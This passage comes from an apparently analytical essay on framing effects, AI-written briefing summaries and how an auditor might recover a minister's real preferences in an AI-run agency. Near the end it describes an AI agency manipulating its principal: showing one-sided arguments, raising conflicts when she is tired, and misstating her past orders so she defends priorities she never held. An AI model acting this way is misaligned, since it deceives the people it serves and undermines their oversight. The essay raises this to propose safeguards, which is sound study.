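Other studies suggest that office-holders are less easily swayed than students. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) put political choices to elected politicians, whose answers violated expected utility theory. But the politicians seemed more rational than students because they were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses, which should make them less susceptible to framing. An earlier version, *How Politicians Make Decisions* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2004), concluded that expertise may weaken departures from rational choice. The published abstract stresses that framing effects do not disappear with expertise, which is compatible with the earlier conclusion.

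Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, reached a similar result with Dutch members of parliament, using some tasks with real payments. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Votes also seemed to matter more than policy in setting the reference point from which they judged gains and losses. A minister who judges every option by her standing with voters already has a reference point, so the framing of a briefing may have less influence on it.

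Sheffer and colleagues' data contain a similar hint. They also asked people to choose between $10 million for a community centre soon and larger sums in two years, raising the later sum step by step. They classed 30% of politicians and 50% of citizens as answering inconsistently. But the politicians had an interviewer, while the citizens filled in an online form, which might explain much of the difference.

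Vis and Stolwijk's *In “A League of Their Own?”* (2022) compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students on other errors of judgment and found few differences. Both groups tended to rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank employee than a bank employee, which cannot be true, though students did so slightly more often. The paper also describes a meta-analysis by Kertzer, who found that experiments usually have similar effects on elites and on the public. That agrees with most of the framing results, although a comparison involving a small sample of politicians can easily miss a modest difference.

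| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffer and colleagues | 154 members of parliament; 1,557 citizens | Gain or loss wording | Took the risk: politicians 41% and 80%; citizens 36% and 71% |
| Sheffer and colleagues | 377 members of parliament; 4,375 citizens | Which economic plan was the existing one | Chose the existing plan: politicians 67%; citizens 64% |
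| Sheffer and colleagues | 382 members of parliament; 4,415 citizens | Shortfall of $50 million or $200 million | Voted to extend: politicians 86% and 81%; citizens 72% and 70% |
| Sheffer and Loewen | 440 US municipal politicians | Wording; reminder of accountability | Wording changed choices; the reminder raised risk-taking among those seeking re-election |
| Banuri and colleagues | 2,591 World Bank and DfID staff | "Saved" or "die" | Recommended the risk: 22% and 65% |
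| Banuri and colleagues | 81 DfID economists, later 39 pairs | Wording; answering alone or in pairs | Gap of 17 points alone, slightly larger in pairs |
| Kuehnhanss and colleagues | 127 students and professionals | Positive or negative wording | Took the risk: bailout 25% and 65%; trade 30% and 49%; jobs 22% and 48% |
| Christensen and Moynihan | 578 Danish councillors; 1,245 members of the public | Whether people had to justify their answer | Effect of prior attitudes: councillors from 35 to 54 points; public from 51 to 34 |
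| *Understanding Micro-Level Budgeting Behavior* | 1,825 Dutch municipal budgeters | Anchors, budget labels, emphasis on gains and other cues | Anchors, labels and emphasis on gains shifted preferred budgets |

Experience may shrink the framing effect a little, but there is no good evidence that experience removes it. The objection that premise 3 holds only for laboratory volunteers therefore looks weak, at least for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble.

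### From a survey question to a real decision

A stronger objection is that these people were not governing when they answered. Christensen and Moynihan warn that their task was hypothetical, stylized and quick. Councillors who did not have to justify their answer had the school figures open for an average of 24 seconds. A minister facing a real outbreak would have more at stake. She would also normally have time to ask questions, staff to answer them and opponents eager to describe her choice differently.

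Framing can also affect decisions with real stakes. Bütler and Maréchal, in *Framing Effects in Political Decision Making*, studied a Swiss ballot with two almost identical proposals to lower the retirement age. Parties, the government and interest groups made the same recommendations on both, yet approval differed by nearly seven percentage points. The voters may have thought about the question less than a minister would, and the proposals differed in emphasis, so the figure can't be compared directly with results from the disease problem. Still, it is much smaller than the gaps of around 40 points in the surveys, which is reason not to assume that a real cabinet decision would swing as much as a survey answer.

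Rivals could help by supplying the description that the briefing left out. They also change how politicians respond to information. Mullin's *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* reports an experiment with more than 650 elected local officials in the United States. News coverage of infrastructure failures increased support for a costly repair project, but only among officials who had faced an opponent at their last election. Whether this responsiveness is good depends on whether the coverage was accurate and important, which a politician worried about losing her seat has some reason to find out.

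The most important difference between these experiments and real decisions is that ministers have staff, and this is the difference an AI-run agency would reduce most. Today a civil servant who dislikes a submission can redraft it, or tell the minister that the sure programme leaves 400 people dead. In an AI-run agency, the systems that wrote the briefing would also do most of the checking and answer most of the minister's questions about it. Reading a short text alone and then choosing is unlike how ministers decide now, but it may be closer to how the principal of such an agency would decide, unless she kept some advisers of her own.

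## Experiments with AI-written summaries

In an AI-run agency, the minister would mostly read summaries of documents she never opens. Any effect on her orders would depend on how often AI systems change the framing of what they summarize, and on whether readers then decide differently.

### How often a summary changes the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six language models summarize 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

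They also tested whether the models gave too much weight to the beginning of a text. They cut each original into thirds and used software to score how similar its summary was to each third, with 1 as the highest score. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle one, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

The table combines figures from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), with figures for Qwen and Gemma that Alessa and colleagues later gave to peer reviewers.

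| Model | Changed tone: reviews | Changed tone: interviews | Favoured beginning: reviews | Favoured beginning: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

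All six models are now old, and most were small for their time. But the problem may persist in newer models, since the two most recent of the six, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the tone more often than the other four (35.5% of cases on average, against 21.9%).

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a review and its summary are unrelated, it would report a change in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%). That is close to the rate of change reported for three of the models on reviews. The real share of falsely reported changes is probably lower, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

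Most of the changes were also mild. The four older models' most common change to a product review was from positive to neutral, so the typical altered summary undersold the product. Only about 4% of their summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

A peer reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had not compared the models with human summarizers, who also choose what to stress. The researchers agreed that they could not say which would do better, but replied that people could not write summaries at the scale AI systems already do. That reply doesn't help the minister's auditor, who would want to know whether the minister's briefings got worse when AI replaced the civil servants who used to write them.

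### Tests of more recent models

There seems to be no comparable rate for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models summarized 1,000 political news articles, divided about equally between left, centre and right according to the ratings service AllSides. Gemini 3 Pro then judged the political slant of every summary. When the five commercial models were told to summarize faithfully, the slant it assigned to their summaries matched the article's label only 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

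Kennedy and colleagues conclude that AI summaries drift towards the political centre. Their evidence is weak, because the labels are hard to recover even from the full articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the nine models at this task, recovered the correct label 48% of the time.

The results for deliberate slant are more convincing. When the models were told to write left-leaning summaries, the judge rated 95% of Grok 4's and 89% of GPT-5's as left-leaning. For right-leaning summaries, the figures were 83% and about 60%. An agency could therefore slant a briefing with a one-line instruction.

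The minister might also introduce a slant herself. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with questions that contained a premise favouring one political side or the other. Qwen 3.6 27B's answers differed by an average of 1.26 points on a five-point scale, depending on the premise. If the minister asked why the sure programme was the responsible choice, she might get her own opinion back, presented as the agency's advice.

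Evidence is mixed on whether the order of source material affects a summary. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that input position made very little difference when language models summarized several news articles together. The models included Gemma-3-27B, which had often favoured the beginning of a single text in Alessa and colleagues' test. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) notes that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro often writes shorter and more abstract summaries, which may contain fewer specific details. For the minister, a missing detail such as the closure of schools could matter more than the order of the rest.

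### Shoppers who read altered summaries

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether altered summaries affect decisions. They recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper describes people as 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%.

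According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose these items for their extreme framing changes. Every summary turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, which the four older models did only about 4% of the time. If such summaries raised purchases by 31 points and all others had no effect, the average effect across all summaries would be a little over one point. It could be negative, given how often the models made a good review sound neutral.

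The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly wrong summary can mislead people, but we can't infer much from it about ordinary summaries. It also gives no reason to think that anyone's preferences changed. The participants presumably wanted a good headset whichever text they read, and the summary gave some of them a false impression of which headsets were good.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods of preventing such errors, including telling the model not to alter the sentiment and making it summarize each third of a text separately. Some methods worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

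In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order. In their preregistered experiment, 278 Americans considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries by hand to produce a positive and a negative version of each. For example, one version described a product as easy to set up and the other described it as hard to set up. Participants rated each product on five-point scales after reading its description, after reading the summary and after reading four customer reviews. The summary came either before or after the reviews.

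The summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, and people followed them more than the summary when the two conflicted. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even in conditions where the summary had shifted their attitudes more.

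This suggests that the minister should read some of the underlying documents, ideally before the summary, and that an auditor shouldn't rely on her own account of what persuaded her.

### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

The summaries in these shopping experiments gave people new and sometimes false information. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries that added nothing to what was already on the page. In a preregistered experiment, 2,004 American adults looked at mock search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

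GPT-4o wrote 100-word summaries of these results, each covering only the benefits or only the harms. Some participants saw a summary at the top of the page, others saw one in the middle, and a control group saw only the search results. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its stance on six-point scales, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Benefit-framed summary | Harm-framed summary |
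|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| View on restricting it by law | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The differences between the two columns were not statistically significant either, so they don't establish that harms persuade people more than benefits do. Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though not significantly on intentions or policy support. These effects were modest and came from a single reading, in a study that took people less than five minutes.

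Benefit-framed summaries influenced attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic or who generally trusted AI more. A minister who relies on her agency to explain an unfamiliar disease may well fit both descriptions. Labelling the briefing as AI-written might not make her more sceptical. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, found that disclosing an AI system's involvement in a news article made it seem modestly more trustworthy to readers.

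Xu and colleagues' results may reflect a mistaken belief about the evidence rather than a change in what people want, even though the control group had access to the same facts. Few people read every search result with care, and someone who expected the overview to be balanced would have inferred from a list of benefits that the evidence for raw milk was good. A reader makes a similar inference when "saved" suggests that a programme has done better than expected.

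The questions also make it hard to separate beliefs from wishes. Participants rated drinking raw milk on three scales, bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise, and Xu and colleagues averaged the ratings. Whether raw milk is harmful is largely a question of fact, so a person's score could change even if she cared about her health as much as before.

### Investors and the questions they ask

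Some evidence comes from financial news, where readers have money at stake. Cho, Huang and colleagues studied AI summaries in the Wall Street Journal for their paper *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Media*. Their sample, according to LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*, was 1,734 articles about 158 firms between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third of the articles had AI summaries. Ethier's *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest Assumptions* (2026) reports that articles with summaries led to higher trading volume and stronger market reactions. If the newspaper tended to add summaries to bigger stories, that could explain some of the difference.

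Cho and colleagues also ran experiments in which business students read articles with or without a summary. The summaries seemed to improve students' understanding and memory of the full article, but also to draw their attention to the highlighted points. Neither effect requires a change in preferences, since most investors want a good return whatever they have been reading.

Another experiment is closer to the minister's position, because it involved investors questioning the managers who run firms on their behalf. *Annual Conference*, a programme from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, describes a field experiment with AI summaries for investors. Firms with summaries received 46% more questions from investors than other firms, and the questions followed the topics in the summaries more closely. Managers also gave longer and more detailed answers.

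More questions and fuller answers improve oversight, but they are a poor way to discover what the agency's summary left out if that summary also shapes the minister's questions. She could question officials for an hour about vaccine supplies without learning that the schools would close.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

A minister's ranking of programmes depends on what she expects each one to do and on how much she values those results. In the standard theory, the value of a programme is

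Σ b(outcome) × u(outcome)

where b is the probability she gives to each outcome, and u is the value she puts on it. A briefing can reverse her ranking by changing b while u stays the same.

Suppose she values certainty as much as 30 extra lives and considers a month of school closures as bad as 50 deaths. If the briefing leaves out the closures, the sure programme scores 200 + 30 = 230 and the risky one scores 200, so she orders the sure one. If the briefing mentions them, the sure programme scores 230 − 50 = 180, so she orders the risky one, even though her values haven't changed.

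Most AI summaries in these experiments changed the emphasis or content of their source, so they could have affected readers in this way. The experiments therefore add little support to premise 3, which is about equivalent briefings. If the minister's order changes when "200 saved" becomes "400 dead", and she has neither misread the numbers nor inferred anything from the wording, the change must come from how she values the outcomes.

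Emphasis can cause the same difficulty. If the briefing has three pages on deaths and one line on schools, she might give schools less weight than if the lengths were reversed, even if she reads and believes all of it. Giving her the facts would not undo this, because she already has them.

Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of change by asking readers for their forecasts as well as their choices. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* applies this method to AI systems that give financial advice. Cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the systems' investment recommendations, but the systems' probability estimates stayed close to correct. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report a similar comparison for human readers, so it is unknown how much of the influence they found came from changed beliefs.

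An auditor could use the same method. Before giving an order, the minister could write down how many deaths and weeks of closure she expects from each programme. If one briefing led her to expect no closures and another led her to expect four weeks, the auditor would know to look for an error or omission. If her forecasts matched but her orders differed, the briefing would probably have affected how she valued the outcomes. Writing down the forecasts might itself influence her order, though, by making the numbers more prominent than anything she couldn't easily count.

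### What a fact check could catch

The distinction gives the auditor a way to sort the possible problems with a briefing:

| Change to the briefing | Example | Would a fact check catch it? | What happens to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | It says the schools will stay open, when they will close | Yes | Usually recoverable by correcting the error and asking again |
| Changed tone | A doubtful scientific report becomes a confident summary | Yes, if the checker reads the report | Usually recoverable in the same way |
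| Omission | It doesn't mention the closures | Only if the checker looks for missing facts | Usually recoverable by supplying the facts |
| Different stress on facts she already knows | Three pages on deaths and one line on schools | No | Uncertain if her order depends on the stress |
| Equivalent wording | "200 saved" becomes "400 dead" | No | Uncertain if her order depends on the wording |

False statements, changes of tone and omissions can do great harm, and on the evidence so far, AI summaries often change the tone. But all three can occur even when the principal has a fixed wish. They fail to inform her, and she would have reason to object as soon as she found out. In the cases in the last two rows, she could know everything the agency knows and still have no way of telling which of her orders to trust.

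None of these experiments tested a principal directing an AI-run organization. The participants were mostly shoppers, survey volunteers, students and investors, and most of them read a few short texts once. A minister directing an AI-run agency would read its briefings for years. She might learn to recognize its habits or come to share its priorities.

She could also ask for the underlying documents. Access to such documents reduced the influence of the summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it would help here only if the documents were independent of the agency. Customers wrote the reviews in that experiment, whereas AI systems would write many of the reports on which the minister's briefing is based. To check for omissions, the auditor would need evidence from outside the agency, such as hospital records or a call to a head teacher.

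## Experiments in which people reconsider conflicting choices

Outside records can correct a false or incomplete briefing, but they won't help if the minister knows all the facts and still gives a different order under each wording. The auditor could then show her both orders and ask which one she stands by. If she settles on one after seeing the conflict, there is some reason to think it is her real wish, and premise 4 would fail for this decision. Several teams have run experiments like this, mostly with choices about money.

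### Two conflicting answers on one screen

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students imagined being 35 and chose between a safe investment and a risky one, which led to further choices at 50. The payoffs were the amounts they would have available to spend each year after 65.

The students saw the same plans in several forms. In one form, a plan gave them an equal chance of facing either of two gambles at age 50. One gamble paid $225,000 or $108,000 with equal probability, and the other paid $108,000 or $52,000 with equal probability. In another form, the same plan was a single gamble with a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Anyone who prefers this plan to another in one form should prefer it in the other, but 26.1% of the choices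 conflicted when the researchers compared them across these two forms.

Each student then saw her conflicting choices side by side on a computer, one pair at a time, and judged whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. If she thought the answers should match, she could pick either option for both, change her mind and keep the conflicting answers, or switch both answers. As a placebo, the program also showed her a random quarter of the pairs on which she had already been consistent.

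The researchers repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later with 237 of the students. Across both sessions, these students made their answers consistent in 46.0% of the conflicts they saw, but revised only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. So people don't change their answers merely because someone invites them to. The table shows what share of the possible conflicts appeared in their choices.

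| What should make no difference | Start of first session | End of first session | Start of second session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a gamble appears in two stages or one | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Whether the choice belongs to a plan that includes earlier choices | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| All six comparisons | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

The middle row is the exception. In one version of the question, a student only chooses between two investments at age 50. In another, the same choice is part of a plan in which she has already turned down the safe investment at 35. In standard theory the rejected option is irrelevant, but the students' answers depended on it as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. Some students may really care about what they gave up. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model in which giving up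 a sure sum makes people take more risk, but about as many students became more cautious as took more risk. Random error could also produce that balance, though it is unclear why reconsidering would reduce error everywhere else but not here.

### Pleasing the experimenter

Students may have revised their answers because they thought the researchers wanted consistency. They read on the screen that they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way in a different question, and Benjamin and colleagues later recommended replacing "but" with "and". The placebo prompts can't rule this out, because they contained no such hint. Only 0.6% of explanations for a revision mentioned what the experimenters wanted, though people may be unaware of this influence or reluctant to admit it.

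The exception is some evidence against this explanation. The program pointed out those conflicts in the same way, so students who only wanted to please should have removed them too.

Students' reasons for revising raise a different problem. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, which suggests they had misreported an existing preference. But in 38.4% of cases they chose the reply "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that deliberation helped people understand their preferences, but it could equally mean that the procedure gave them new ones.

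### Whether people settled on the same answer

A student could become consistent by adopting either of her conflicting answers. If she had an underlying preference and reconsidering brought her closer to it, she should have reached similar answers in both sessions. Benjamin and colleagues found that 68.1% of choices were the same in the two sessions before reconsideration, and 72.2% were the same afterward. Random choices would have matched about half the time.

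This is a small improvement. Disagreement between sessions fell by only about an eighth, whereas conflicts within a session had fallen by nearly two-thirds by the end of the experiment. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which could justify some of the disagreement. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their considered choices still differed a few weeks later. An auditor who saw only one session would have overestimated how settled these students' preferences were.

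The researchers also tested whether people's first answers to any of seven forms of question predicted their considered answers. None of the forms predicted them well, and students did not tend to move towards the answers they had given to the simpler questions. This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to skip the reflection by finding a neutral way to write briefings.

When students' choices were circular, the program invited them to rank the options. They declined in 160 of 591 cases, most often because they didn't know which option they preferred. Only 15% of the refusals were because the options seemed equally good. This fits David Krantz's suggestion that a person's preference ordering may be only partial.

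None of these comparisons reworded a gain as a loss, which is how the minister's briefings differ. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers on whether giving reasons reduces that kind of framing effect. Miller and Fagley found in 1991 that the gap between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings disappeared when people wrote down reasons before choosing. Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that writing reasons reduced framing effects in three experiments but didn't eliminate them. Neither paper analysed the reasons, so it is hard to know whether people had thought about the outcomes or just found a defensible answer. Requiring reasons could also increase bias, as it did for the Danish councillors who had to justify their reading of a table.

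### Rules people want to follow

Another approach is to ask people in advance which rules they want their choices to obey. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules from decision theory. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A when the options were A and C. People could apply a rule or make the choice themselves, and either could affect their pay. They adopted these rules about 85% of the time. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give the person C instead of A, and people adopted those only about 10% of the time.

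The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the rules. People who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. In 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and did nothing 37% of the time.

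The opposite rules show roughly how many people will follow any rule on the screen. People who had adopted both a sensible rule and its senseless opposite changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the sensible rule and 19% of conflicts with its opposite. If the 19% reflects mere obedience, obedience could account for nearly half of the 40%. The problem was worse in a shorter online experiment with 500 people, which tested only one rule and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit each of them in 31% of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute much of this to inattention, and a tired minister may not be much more attentive.

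The minister would probably agree that equivalent briefings should lead to the same order. If she sincerely accepts this rule, she has to change one of her two orders, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

### Arguments on both sides

The rule in the online experiment was independence. Roughly, it requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. The economist Maurice Allais published a famous challenge to this idea in 1953, with prizes in millions of francs. His problem can be set out with 100 numbered tickets:

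| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decision A, risky option | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Decision B, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Decision B, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. The other tickets offer the same choice in both decisions, so someone who ignores the common part should play safe both times or take the risk both times. Many people instead take the certain 100 million in decision A and the riskier option in decision B. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the rule, made the same choices when Allais questioned him. After thinking it over, he reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable because certainty is worth something in itself.

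Slovic and Tversky tested both positions in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the rule then read an argument for following it, and vice versa. When everyone chose again, 17 of the 29 made Allais's pair of choices. In a second experiment, people rated both arguments before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the participants found the argument against the rule more compelling, yet most of them followed the rule in Allais's problem.

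The first test is weak evidence because it had only 29 people making imaginary choices, but other researchers have since repeated it with 147 people and real payments. After reading the argument for the rule, 53% of those who had broken it changed their choices to follow it. After reading the argument against, 36% of those who had followed it switched to Allais's pattern. About 41% of people broke the rule both before and after reading the arguments.

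These results are less favourable to the rule than Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a rule stated on its own can be seductive because nothing reminds people why they might want to break it. If so, what people endorse on reflection depends partly on which considerations they are shown.

### Three tests for mistakes

An auditor might prefer a test that identifies a mistaken choice without asking the minister to revise it. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and perfect reasoning would have chosen differently.

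In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as $16 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. In another version, both chances were a fifth as large, such as a 20% chance of $16 or a 10% chance of $30. The sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would have played safe half the time. The researchers wanted to know whether two familiar patterns are mistakes, playing safe more than half the time (caution) and playing safe less often when both chances shrink (the common ratio effect).

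*Characterization assessment* tests whether people understood the options. Participants filled in a table with the probability and value of each prize. The patterns in their choices didn't depend on errors in the table. People with correct tables played safe 75% of the time when a certain sum was available, and those with errors did so 67% of the time. The common ratio effect was also larger among those with correct tables, so by this test neither pattern is a mistake.

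*Decision confidence* uses people's own doubts to identify possible mistakes. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When they gave a rating below 50, they chose the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for their other choices, and the common ratio effect reversed. By this test, the lack of caution looks like a mistake.

*Pattern matching* compares gambles with similar problems that have a right answer. In these problems every ticket paid the same amount, which people had to work out, for example by multiplying $30 by 0.5. There was no risk, so the only sensible aim was to pick the larger sum. But people still favoured the option corresponding to the safe one, choosing it 64% of the time, compared with 76% when there was risk. A pattern like the common ratio effect also appeared. Since these patterns were errors in the riskless problems, the test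 implies that they are errors in the gambles too.

So the confidence test and pattern matching lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of choice. Bernheim and colleagues found faults in both tests, so this disagreement doesn't show that the choices have no right answer. Many people who lacked confidence said they were worried about bad luck, were nearly indifferent, or saw more than one reasonable way to weigh the options, and none of these reasons implies a mistake. Pattern matching was distorted because some people thought the riskless problems involved risk. Among people who understood the riskless problems, the patterns were much weaker in those problems but remained strong in the gambles.

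The remaining test, of understanding, is more reliable but misses many mistakes. In the riskless problems, where the researchers knew the right answers, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

The minister's auditor could still use it by treating the forecasts he might ask her to write down before each order as her table. But if her forecasts were correct after both briefings and her orders still differed, he would have no grounds for discarding either order. Bernheim and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can prove a value judgment wrong by citing facts that the person already accepts.

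### Defending a choice one never made

All these procedures depend on people knowing what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University tested whether people do in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005). An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. He then secretly switched the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked the participant to explain the choice. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, people had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. They detected only about a quarter of the switches.

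When people didn't notice that the faces had been switched, they explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations were as emotionally engaged, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Interviews afterward suggested that people had missed the switch and weren't just being polite.

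The participants may have had only weak preferences between the faces, which would make the switches easier to miss. An independent group had judged the two women in each pair equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. But when the Lund group later ran a similar experiment with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

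People can fail to notice that their choice has been switched and still keep their original preference. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes an experiment on investments and pensions in which people received options they hadn't chosen. Among the replies from people who didn't notice, 62% kept to their original preferences and 20% implied a significant change. Most of these people seem to have had a view about what they wanted, even though they didn't check whether they had got it.

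But some attitudes do change, and the change can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. People corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the position they had supposedly taken. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results, and people more involved in politics were no better at spotting the alterations.

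This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a considered answer reveals a wish the person already had. The participants reflected, gave reasons and kept roughly the same view a week later. An auditor would look for these signs, but the experimenters had supplied the view. Like the students whose prices followed an arbitrary number, these people could be coherent about something they hadn't originally wanted.

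### Who runs the reflection

If the minister sees both briefings, understands them and chooses the sure programme, the auditor learns that she now rejects her earlier order for the risky one. That is a good reason to act on her new choice. It doesn't show that she wanted the sure programme all along, or that she would have reached the same answer if she had reconsidered in a different way. Whether there is an ideal preference that such reflection could bring her closer to is a philosophical question, but the auditor can at least find out how much the minister's answer depends on the procedure.

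An AI-run agency is the obvious party to run the procedure. It would hold the records of her earlier orders, notice the conflicts between them and write the arguments for each side. If it favoured the risky programme, it could show her only Allais-style arguments for it, or bring up a conflict when she was tired and likely to accept whatever it recommended. It could also misstate her record. Telling her "In March you decided to put a chance of saving everyone first" might lead her to defend a priority she never had. An accidental error in the summary of her past decisions could have the same effect.

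Some precautions are simple. The auditor could keep signed copies of the minister's orders outside the agency, so that nobody has to rely on the agency's account of them. Someone independent could present the conflict to her with arguments for both programmes, and include some placebo prompts that suggest changing a considered answer back to the original one, as Benjamin and colleagues propose for future experiments. If she changed her answer whenever she was prompted to, her endorsements would be weak evidence of what she wants.

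The most useful check would be to repeat the exercise some weeks later on a similar decision, starting with the opposite wording and without reminding her of the earlier result. If she reached the same kind of answer both times, the auditor would have a fairly good baseline for similar decisions. If her answer followed whichever briefing she read first, he would know that reflection had not settled her preference, however firmly she defended her latest order.

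## Formal methods for recovering a preference from frame-dependent choices

When the minister's orders keep changing with the wording, the auditor can look for what they all have in common instead of for the one true order. The minister may switch between two programmes but reject a third every time. Economists have worked out how to build a partial baseline from such consistent choices, and have also developed a statistical method for groups in which each person has answered only once.

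### Choices that depend on a menu and a frame

In the textbook model, a person's choice depends only on the menu, the set of options open to her. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, make it depend on a frame as well. In their title, A is the menu and f is the frame. Because A stands for a policy below, c(M, f) will stand for the option she picks from menu M under frame f.

They define a frame as observable information that should be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. A matchmaker reasonably picks different men for different women, but the woman is not a frame, because each pairing is a different outcome. The "saved" and "die" briefings are frames in this sense only if the minister can learn nothing relevant from the choice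 of verb, which some psychologists doubt.

In the simplest kind of framing effect, each frame brings one consideration to mind, and the person ranks all the options by that consideration and chooses the top one. The minister in the next example behaves this way.

### Comparisons that survive every frame

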